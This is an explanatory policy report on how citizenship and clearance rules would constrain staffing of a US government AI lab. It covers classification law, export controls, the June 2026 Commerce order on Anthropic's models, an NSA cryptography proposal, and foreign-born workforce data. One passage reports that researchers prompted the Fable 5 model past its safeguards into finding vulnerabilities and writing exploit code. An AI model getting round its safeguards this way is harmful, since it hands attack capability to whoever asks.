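# Citizenship and Security Clearance Requirements as Barriers to Staffing a US Government AI Lab

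## What a clearance is and where a government AI lab would need one

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Generally, only US citizens can get one. This rule would affect hiring at a government AI lab, which here means a lab that builds frontier AI models and that a US agency runs, pays a contractor to run, or leaves in private hands under government security rules. Most people who know how to build these models work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and a large share of them were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but others live in the US on green cards or temporary visas, and the citizenship rule could keep them from working at a government AI lab.

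### Levels, compartments and the Energy Department's own system

Executive Order 13526, from 2009, sorts national security information into three levels according to the harm a leak could do. Information is Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". A clearance at one level also covers the levels below it.

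Some information carries extra restrictions on top of its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is material that comes from or concerns intelligence sources and methods. Agencies divide it into named compartments, and a person who already has the clearance gains access to them one at a time, after a separate approval and another secrecy agreement. SCI is therefore not a level above Top Secret, though people often describe it that way. A special access program similarly restricts information about a single project, usually a military one. The Pentagon developed its early stealth aircraft this way, so an officer with a Top Secret clearance could work in the same building and know nothing about them.

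The Department of Energy has a parallel system because nuclear weapons information falls under its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines such information as Restricted Data. The department's Q authorization covers material up to Top Secret, including Restricted Data. Its L authorization covers ordinary Secret material but only the Confidential tier of Restricted Data. Anyone planning a government AI lab would encounter both authorizations early, since the department owns the national laboratories and many of the government's largest computers.

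Restricted Data is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever comes up with it, but the executive order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. The weights of a commercial model (the learned numbers that make up the trained system) are therefore not classified just because the model is dangerous. Before they could be classified, the government would have to gain control of them by contract or purchase, or Congress would have to pass a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act.

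A lab needs cleared people wherever it keeps classified information, which could be a small part of the lab or nearly all of it. A team that adapts a model to intercepted communications needs clearances, while a team that writes training code on an open network does not. But if the agency puts the training computers in a building accredited for SCI, the engineers who repair them need clearances or an escort, even if they never read an intelligence report. If the agency also classifies the model's weights, most of the research jobs require clearances too.

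### Eligibility, access and need-to-know

A person who "has a clearance" is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. Agencies decide eligibility through adjudication, which means reviewing the results of a background investigation and judging whether the person can be trusted at that level. To see a particular classified document, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that information. Top Secret eligibility alone doesn't entitle a researcher who tests models for biological risks to see the cyber team's classified work.

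Eligibility slows staffing more than need-to-know does because it requires an investigation, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually conducts. A manager can decide need-to-know in an afternoon.

People cannot start that investigation themselves. An agency or an approved contractor must first have a position that requires access, then nominate a specific person for it. The contractor also needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, which an agency or an already cleared company must sponsor. Under the rules, agencies must keep the number of cleared people to the minimum the work requires, and contractors may not build up a pool of cleared employees for possible future contracts. A contractor may begin the process for a new recruit once the recruit has accepted a written job offer, but the offer must be for a real job.

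A frontier lab that expects the government to take a larger role in its work two years from now therefore cannot have its research staff cleared now as a precaution. It first needs a classified contract, and it can then sponsor only the people that contract requires.

### Five statuses

Where a researcher stands depends first on legal status, and five cases cover almost everyone a lab might want to hire.

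| Status | Foreign person under export control law? | Open to an ordinary clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen by birth | No | Yes |
| Naturalized citizen | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident (green card) | No | No |
| Visa holder in the United States | Yes, in general | No |
| Foreign national abroad | Yes | No |

A citizen by birth was born in the United States or, under certain conditions, to American parents elsewhere. A naturalized citizen was born with another nationality and acquired American citizenship later. Both have the same formal standing for clearances, although relatives and property abroad can weigh heavily in adjudication. Birthplace is only a rough guide to such ties, because some citizens by birth grew up abroad and some naturalized citizens have lived in the United States since early childhood.

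Permanent residents may live and work in the United States indefinitely. Visa holders may do so for a limited time and under conditions that often tie them to one employer. They usually join AI companies through the H-1B visa for skilled workers, the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, or the work period that follows a student visa. A foreign national abroad needs a visa to enter the country, and without one would have to work for the lab remotely.

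The foreign-born therefore include people who can hold a clearance, since being a naturalized citizen does not by itself disqualify anyone.

The middle row of the table causes the most confusion because export control law and clearance rules treat permanent residents differently. Suppose a researcher from India has a green card and works for an American chip designer. Her employer may show her export-controlled chip technology without a licence, since export control law counts permanent residents, along with protected refugees and asylees, as US persons. If she were still on an H-1B visa, showing her the same technology inside the United States would be a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to India, and the company might need a licence. Now suppose the company wins a Pentagon contract that involves Secret data. Neither she nor a colleague on an H-1B would be eligible for an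 ordinary clearance, whatever their records, though narrow exceptions exist for people with rare expertise.

A company can therefore comply fully with export control law while employing permanent residents on its most sensitive teams, yet have to exclude those same people from any classified work it takes up. Frontier labs have some experience with export controls, including an export order to Anthropic in 2026, but few of their researchers have any experience with clearance rules.

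### Three forms a government AI lab could take

An agency-run lab is one that the government both owns and operates, such as the Naval Research Laboratory. Its scientists are federal employees. The agency pays them on federal scales, sponsors their clearances and in many cases also adjudicates those clearances. This kind of lab would be the hardest for foreign researchers to join, because most civil service jobs are open only to citizens, even when the work is unclassified.

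In a **contractor-operated** lab, the government owns the site and a contractor runs it. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way. Los Alamos staff, for instance, work for Triad National Security, a company that a group of universities and a research organization formed to run the lab. The department decides on the staff's Q and L authorizations. A contractor has more freedom over pay than an agency does. It can also hire foreign nationals for unclassified work, and several of the laboratories hire many.

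A frontier lab that stayed private under government security rules would keep its own employees and shareholders and take on classified work under contract, as aircraft makers do. The contracting agency would sponsor the company for a facility clearance. The company's security officer would then put forward individual employees, DCSA would investigate them, and a government office would decide whether to clear them. The senior manager in charge of the cleared business must be a citizen with a clearance, and officials also examine whether foreign owners could influence the company.

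The citizenship rule for clearances is the same in all three forms of lab. An agency-run lab would start with almost no staff and would never hire most of the people who don't meet the rule. A private lab would already employ such people, many in senior research posts, and would have to decide what work they could continue. A private lab would therefore be the easiest to staff, but securing it would probably cause the most disruption.

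### How things stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States had no government AI lab in any of these forms, but its policy left room for one. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Agencies are generally to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but they "may" develop their own where a commercial product does not meet their security or mission needs. The memorandum does not order them to do so or provide a budget for it.

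Three provisions of the memorandum bear on staffing. In the first, Trump gave his science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until early September, to draw up a plan for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing. The plan is to include new AI computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements". Such facilities need cleared staff, so this is the part of the memorandum most likely to create jobs that foreign researchers cannot take.

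The second concerns the companies' own staff. Within 120 days the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced AI from theft. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and better security for data centers. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the arrangement as voluntary. This vetting need not lead to a clearance. Even if the government told a company that it had no concerns about a Canadian engineer, she would still be ineligible to see a Secret document.

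The third is a plan for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a body of experts from outside the government whom agencies could call on. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, was to begin setting it up within the same 120 days. Crowell points out that the memorandum contains no explanation of how the reserve will work, and that companies may come to feel that taking part is a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. It also does not specify whether members must be citizens or hold clearances, which would determine how much of the field the reserve could draw on. Trump also told agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities for AI specialists. Those can narrow the gap with industry salaries, but they do not make noncitizens eligible for clearances. Nothing else in the published text changes who may hold a clearance, although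 Trump also ordered a classified annex.

So far, the government has brought private models into classified settings and left the companies to build them. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Each company needs some cleared staff to install and support the models, but this arrangement does not require clearances for the much larger number of people who train them.

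Two other federal efforts have names that could suggest a government AI lab. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission as an Energy Department program to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) presents it as a joint effort of the national laboratories, industry and universities on a shared platform of supercomputers, experimental facilities and data. Much of the AI comes from outside companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Companies have contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

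Genesis does build some models of its own. A Department of Energy fact sheet describes teams with experts from all 17 national laboratories, and in August the Department of Energy (2026) invited companies and universities to contribute to a family of foundation models for science. The first is Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced with the company Arcee AI. But these models are open-weight, so anyone may download them, and the finished product contains nothing for a clearance to protect. The program is closer to a public research consortium than to a closed frontier lab. It could still become the basis for a closed lab, since NSPM-11 also directs the Energy Secretary to use Genesis to develop AI for national security missions. Such a lab would most naturally be contractor-operated.

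The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials and has no laboratory. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, who chairs it, sets government-wide policy on clearances as Director of National Intelligence. Another member, Scott Kupor, heads the Office of Personnel Management, which sets standards for vetting federal employees and is responsible for creating the expert reserve. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members commissioned a report on AI risks at that meeting and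 discussed no new laws or rules.

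## Deciding which AI work to close to uncleared staff

The number of people a government AI lab would lose to the citizenship rule depends on how much of its work officials close. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, including 400 noncitizens spread evenly across its teams. If officials close only the tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and 30 people run those tests, about 12 noncitizens have to move to other work. If officials close everything that involves the lab's newest model, and 800 people use it, 320 noncitizens have to move.

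The law limits which AI work officials can close to uncleared staff. Each legal tool they can use covers different information and excludes a different group of people.

### Four legal tools

Staff need clearances to work with information classified under Executive Order 13526. An official may classify information only if it falls under one of eight listed subjects and the official can describe the damage that a leak would do. The subjects include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, so most of what worries officials about AI would qualify. The government must also own or control the information, which is a harder condition to meet. An agency-run or contractor-operated lab meets it from the first training run, but a private lab meets it only for work done under a government contract. The order forbids officials to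 classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, which could keep some work on training methods unclassified.

Information can be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act even if the government doesn't own it. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. If a private lab's model produced part of a bomb design during a safety test, the Energy Department could treat the output as Restricted Data even though no official had asked for it. Courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this against private people. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The Act applies only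 to nuclear information, so it doesn't restrict other AI work.

Secrecy orders on patents also apply to private inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if an agency head decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year at a time. The inventor may not describe it to anyone, American or foreign, who did not already know about it. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking and communications interception agency, used such an order against a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government withdrew the order after he protested publicly. A lab can avoid these orders by not applying for patents, and labs already keep many of their training methods as trade secrets.

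Export controls are the most flexible of the four. The Commerce Department can apply them to technology that a company owns outright, and under the deemed-export rule they apply even inside the company's offices. They exclude fewer people than a clearance requirement does, since permanent residents keep their access and citizens need no investigation. A company can also apply for licences for employees who would otherwise be excluded. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that the company must keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. Nationals of some partner countries don't need a licence for certain technology, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Separate, stricter rules cover military technology, under which the policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese nationals.

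Export controls do not cover published information, so they generally do not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. They also exempt fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but that exemption is of little use to a lab that keeps its methods secret.

### What a lab might close

Model weights are the obvious first thing to close, because a thief who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it. The few people who need to move the raw files are the engineers who run training, those who serve the model to users, and some of the security staff. Many other employees can work with the model through an internal interface that does not let them copy it. Closing only the weights would therefore exclude few people from their current work, provided the lab built such an interface and officials agreed that using the model did not count as access to the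 weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings or retrain it for new tasks often need the weights themselves, and some of them would have to be cleared or reassigned.

Training methods are harder to close because nearly the whole research staff knows some of them. They may still be worth protecting, since a good method helps a rival with every later model, whereas stolen weights go out of date. But foreign researchers already know these methods and can take them to another employer. A secrecy rule would only keep them from learning new methods, which they may be the best people to invent. The rule would protect more in a new lab that developed its own techniques from the start than in a frontier lab that came under government rules with its staff already in place.

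Source code is an intermediate case. It records the training methods in usable detail and can expose weaknesses in the lab's security, but almost every engineer reads or changes it, and much of it does routine work common to any software company. A lab could close only the few parts that contain its most valuable techniques to uncleared staff. That would divide a codebase that its engineers are used to sharing, and those without access would have trouble fixing faults that began in the closed parts.

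Closing unreleased models would affect most of the staff, because researchers both test them and use them in their own work. Just Security notes that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions, so an employee could get one to produce export-controlled information. That is a reason to limit who may use these models and to record what users ask. One argument against a full closure is that the secret may last only until the model's release, and in the meantime foreign engineers without access would have to work with weaker tools than their colleagues.

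The case for closure is strongest for tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People who run these tests may see dangerous information that did not exist in that form before. The teams are also small, and a lab can separate their work from the rest. According to Just Security, existing export law may require labs to exclude certain employees from some of these tests, whatever happens with clearances. Closure hinders the engineers who build a model's safeguards, because they need to know what problems the tests found in order to fix them.

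Cyber tests are harder to restrict to cleared staff, because finding a flaw to attack a system is much the same task as finding it to repair the system. A lab that closed all work on software vulnerabilities to uncleared staff would also close a good deal of ordinary programming to them.

Computing infrastructure involves a different set of people: data center technicians, network engineers, and the staff of cloud companies and building contractors. Anyone with administrator rights or a key to the server room may be able to get around every other control, which is a good reason to require clearances for people with that access. Many of these jobs need less specialized AI knowledge than research does, so a lab could more easily fill them with citizens. But many of these people work for suppliers, so the lab would have to impose its rules on those companies.

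An official trying to gain the most security while losing the fewest researchers would probably start by closing weapons tests, custody of the raw weights and control of the computers to uncleared staff. The lab would lose far more people by closing training methods and the whole codebase, and foreign staff who had already learned them would keep that knowledge.

### The order of June 12, 2026

In 2026 the government twice moved toward closing AI work at private labs to some employees, both times without first sorting assets this way. Officials first floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models in general. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order on AI, according to Just Security's account of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a very similar restriction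 on one company.

On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same.

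Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 12, 2026. It required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before any export of either of two models, including deemed exports, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

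Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its own foreign employees lost access too, though Anthropic could probably have identified them, since American employers must record whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with temporary permission to work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order against "any foreign national", which would include green card holders. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as covering foreign persons, an export law term that excludes green card holders. At a lab with many permanent residents, whole teams might have to stop working under the first definition but not the second.

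The legal basis was weak. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate remote access. Four members of Congress, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), asked whether Lutnick had followed the legally required notice process and whether other labs would receive such letters. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the suit after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The case therefore did not settle whether the department had the authority to issue the order.

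On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter as also exempting "Anthropic's foreign national employees" from the licence requirement. He did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and had promised the government expanded early access to future models.

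The department shut foreign staff out of a frontier model in one evening, without investigating any of them, and took two weeks to begin letting them back. It left enforcement to Anthropic, and the threat of penalties led the company to go further than the letter required and cut off American customers as well as foreign ones.

The order covered only two models at one company, and foreign researchers could still use Anthropic's other models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that the same rule, applied to every lab, might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners build them. That seems too strong, since the department could have licensed people individually. But each licence would have needed a separate application, and a lab with hundreds of foreign researchers could have waited a long time to get them all back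 to work.

### The NSA's proposal of December 2026

The second episode began over the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic (2026) later confirmed, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

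The NSA asked the labs to stop their AI cryptography research. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic had paused this work by October and Google by November, and that OpenAI had also paused (Reuters, December 6, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied. The NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

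Reuters added that the NSA was considering more permanent rules and had already shared them with the companies. Under the proposal, people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would see any significant code-breaking results first, and the companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

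This proposal would exclude more people than the June order did. It would bar permanent residents from the work, as well as American citizens who did not yet have clearances. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own research, leaving them unable to read it.

On the other hand, the proposal concerns only code-breaking, which a lab could assign to a small team. But code-breaking is hard to separate from other work. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses during the capability tests they run before every release. A broad rule could therefore cover the people who test each model, and perhaps mathematicians whose work is only loosely connected to encryption.

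It is also unclear what law the NSA would use. Officials may classify information about cryptology, but the companies made these discoveries themselves, and the government does not own a result just because a company reported it. The simplest route would be a contract for the small team to work for the NSA, which could then classify the team's results and sponsor its members for clearances. The alternative is another export control order, which would exclude foreign persons without requiring anyone else to hold a clearance. Either could be challenged in court. In the 1990s the government tried to control the spread of encryption software but eventually gave up most of those controls, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

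The NSA obtained the pause without any of this, by asking for it months before the public knew. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. But a request works only while companies are willing to comply, and this one was already delaying their work. Geo News quotes a source who estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, while some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

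Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. That is a good reason not to expect the secret to last, but a delay of even a few months could be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027 to newer encryption that these weaknesses do not affect, and other organizations need time to do the same. But the pause also stops the labs from looking for further weaknesses, and a clearance rule would keep some of their best cryptographers out of that search after it resumed.

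## How much of the frontier AI workforce is foreign-born or not American

Frontier labs don't publish how many of their staff are American citizens, so nobody outside them knows exactly how many people a clearance rule would exclude. In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that changes in immigration policy could make skilled people harder to recruit and keep, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) reports that the warning included no count of the staff at risk.

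Outside researchers have measured where leading scientists were born or studied, who founds AI companies, who earns doctorates and who gets visas. Their results suggest that more than half of the technical staff at American frontier labs were born abroad. The share who are not US citizens is smaller and much less certain, probably between 30% and 50%.

### Authors of leading research

*Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classed 70% of leading US-based AI researchers as "foreign-born or foreign-educated". CSET's analysts looked at AI papers that people at American institutions published between 2010 and 2021, and listed the 100 researchers with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. The lists overlapped, so they covered 217 people.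 The analysts then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources by hand for a birthplace, high school or degree outside the United States, and found one for at least 152 people. China was the most common country of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with nine.

The analysts left out anyone whose background was unclear, so 152 may be an undercount. But their definition would include an American who went to Oxford for a doctorate. The group also differs from the staff of a frontier lab. About 74% worked mainly at universities while publishing these papers, most were over 45, and CSET thinks most of the immigrants among them arrived before 2010. Those immigrants have had far longer to become citizens than a 30-year-old at OpenAI. The high share of academics may not affect the birthplace figure much, though, because 61 of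 the 100 most-cited researchers worked in industry and the foreign share of that list was almost the same, at 69%.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers a larger and probably younger group. MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions. It treats these researchers as roughly the top 20% of the field and assigns each to the country where they earned their undergraduate degree. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had first degrees from the United States, 38% from China and 25% from other countries. The total share with foreign first degrees was 63%, down from 69% in 2019.

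The 38% is the Chinese share of top AI researchers working in the United States, though some secondary accounts describe it as the Chinese share of all top AI researchers. MacroPolo gives the Chinese share of all authors in its sample as 47%. It also reports that researchers of Chinese and American origin together made up 75% of those at American institutions in 2022, up from 58% in 2019. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives separate figures that add up to those totals. Researchers of Chinese origin rose from 27% to 38%, and those of American origin from 31% to 37%.

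Chinese-trained researchers became a larger part of American AI research between 2019 and 2022, even though a smaller fraction of them worked in the United States, because China was training so many more. About 42% of all authors in 2022 worked at American institutions, and 38% of those were Chinese-trained, so Chinese-trained researchers in the United States made up about 16% of the whole sample. That was about a third of all Chinese-trained authors, down from 56% in 2019.

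*Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites a common estimate that 72% of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from outside the United States. This appears to be MacroPolo's result for the top 2% of researchers worldwide. Only 57% of that group worked in the United States in 2022, so the 72% includes many people who have never worked at an American lab.

A government lab would also need to know whether foreign researchers stay. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 people from MacroPolo's 2019 sample. All 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.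 Of the 87, 41 worked at companies, 40 were professors and six were still in training.

Many of those 87 have probably had time to get green cards, and some may be citizens. The study didn't cover legal status, so it can't show how many a government lab could hire for classified work. It suggests that most established Chinese researchers have been willing to stay despite years of visa trouble and suspicion of espionage. It covers no one who arrived after 2019, and recent arrivals are the least likely to have become citizens.

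### Company staff and founders

The best public evidence on the make-up of a single lab's team comes from Meta. In a June 2025 memo, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 researchers who were joining the company's new Superintelligence Lab. Metz and Tan (2025), who saw the memo, report that all 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries and that seven were born in China (*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

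Eleven star recruits are too few to represent a lab's staff, and Zuckerberg picked them for their reputations. The following month, an X user posted what he said was an anonymous employee's list of the whole 44-person team. According to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* (2025), half of the people on the list came from China and 75% were first-generation immigrants. Meta did not confirm the list. If it is accurate, it also provides some evidence about other labs, because 40% of the team had come from OpenAI and 20% from DeepMind. But Meta had spent heavily to hire these people away, and they may not resemble the colleagues they left.

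A frontier lab also employs many engineers who never publish research, and the nearest comparison for them is the local labor market. Kraus reports that about 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born outside the United States. That figure covers everyone from chip designers to people who maintain payroll software, so it is a loose guide to any one company. Still, it gives little reason to expect a lab in the San Francisco area to have mostly American-born engineers alongside its international researchers.

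Figures on company founders are weaker evidence about the workforce than they look. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 25 of the 42 American companies on the Forbes list of 50 promising AI startups for 2025, or 60%, had at least one immigrant founder (*Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants*, 2025). Earlier studies put the share at 66% for the 2019 list and 65% for 2023. A narrower count by the National Foundation for American Policy, which studies immigration, found that 18 of 43 leading AI companies had a founder who first came to the US as an international student (NFAP, 2026).

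These figures are shares of companies with at least one immigrant founder. Suppose every company had three founders, and 26% of all founders were immigrants, distributed at random among the companies. About 41% of companies (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74) would have only American-born founders, and the other 59% would have at least one immigrant founder, close to the share that the Institute for Progress found. The result is therefore compatible with about three-quarters of founders being American-born, and it can't be used as the share of immigrants among staff.

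### Doctorates and visas

Doctorates provide the most direct evidence on nationality because universities record their graduates' citizenship. In *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues (2025) told the White House that foreign nationals earned more than half of American STEM doctorates from 2015 to 2017. CSET cites a lower figure, 44%, for international students in 2017, perhaps because the two sources define STEM differently. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy found a higher share in AI-related fields, where 70% of graduate students came from another country (VOA, 2023).

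Oschinski and colleagues report that 87% of international students who finished computer science doctorates in 2017 said they planned to remain in the United States. According to CSET, about 74% of foreign-born graduates of leading AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once eligible.

These figures record citizenship at graduation. A student from Seoul who graduated in 2016 may have become a US citizen since then, but one who graduated in 2025 almost certainly has not. Doctoral records also omit people who trained abroad and moved later, and the many engineers at frontier labs who don't have a doctorate. The figures are therefore a better guide to a lab's recent research hires than to the rest of its current staff.

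Visa filings provide actual counts for individual labs, but the counts are small. Before asking for an H-1B visa, an employer must have the Labor Department certify an application that covers the job's pay and conditions. From the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to the same quarter of fiscal 2026, certified applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, and from 641 to 765 at Nvidia, a far larger company, according to Business Today (2026), which drew on an analysis by Business Insider. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic over fiscal years 2021 to 2026.

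H-1B approvals include extensions and changes of job, so Anthropic's 219 approvals are not a count of the people it has hired on H-1B visas. At Microsoft, about two-thirds of approvals went to people already on staff (Tilo, 2026, *Two-thirds of Microsoft's H-1B approvals went to existing staff*). Some of the people approved at Anthropic may also have left the company or moved on to green cards. The figure is also not a count of Anthropic's noncitizen employees, because it omits people on O-1 visas, people in the work period after a student visa, and permanent residents who already had green cards when they joined.

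Government policy also affects which visa a lab chooses. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions, which applied mostly to workers coming from overseas. Fortune (2026) reported that companies were using other visas or hiring people who already had an H-1B in response. Courts have since blocked the fee, but while it was in force, a lab could have filed fewer H-1B petitions for people abroad without hiring fewer foreigners.

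The totals for large technology companies are bigger and even less informative. Meta received about 6,300 H-1B approvals in 2025, according to Metz and Tan, but most of its employees don't build frontier models. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, estimates in *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* that only 1.12% of all H-1B approvals in 2024 went to people in AI occupations. That was nearly 1,000 workers nationwide, not counting university researchers. The estimate depends on job titles, so it is probably low for frontier labs, where a person who trains language models may be called a software engineer.

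### From birthplace to citizenship

None of these measurements gives the number of citizens at a lab, which a clearance office would need. Each uses a substitute for citizenship, and the substitutes can classify the same person differently. Brookings, a think tank, gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on the core team for OpenAI's video model, Sora. Wang was born in China, finished high school in Nanjing, and took his undergraduate degree at Berkeley. MacroPolo's method would classify him as American and CSET's would classify him as foreign, but neither would show whether he could hold a clearance.

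These measures can also overstate how many people lack US citizenship. An American who went to college in Montreal would count as Canadian under MacroPolo's method but could apply for a clearance. So could Elon Musk, an American citizen since 2002 whom the Institute for Progress includes among OpenAI's immigrant founders. The tracker's summary describes 42% of top researchers as "foreign nationals" working outside their home country, though MacroPolo assigned them to countries by place of study.

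The share of staff who are not US citizens equals the share who are foreign-born multiplied by the fraction of foreign-born staff who have not naturalized. This calculation uses the Census Bureau's definition of "foreign-born", which is anyone who was not a US citizen at birth.

A lab with 1,000 technical staff in the United States might have 650 who are foreign-born, a share between MacroPolo's 63% and CSET's 70%. According to Census surveys, roughly half of all foreign-born US residents have naturalized. At that rate, 325 of the lab's technical staff, or about a third, would be noncitizens.

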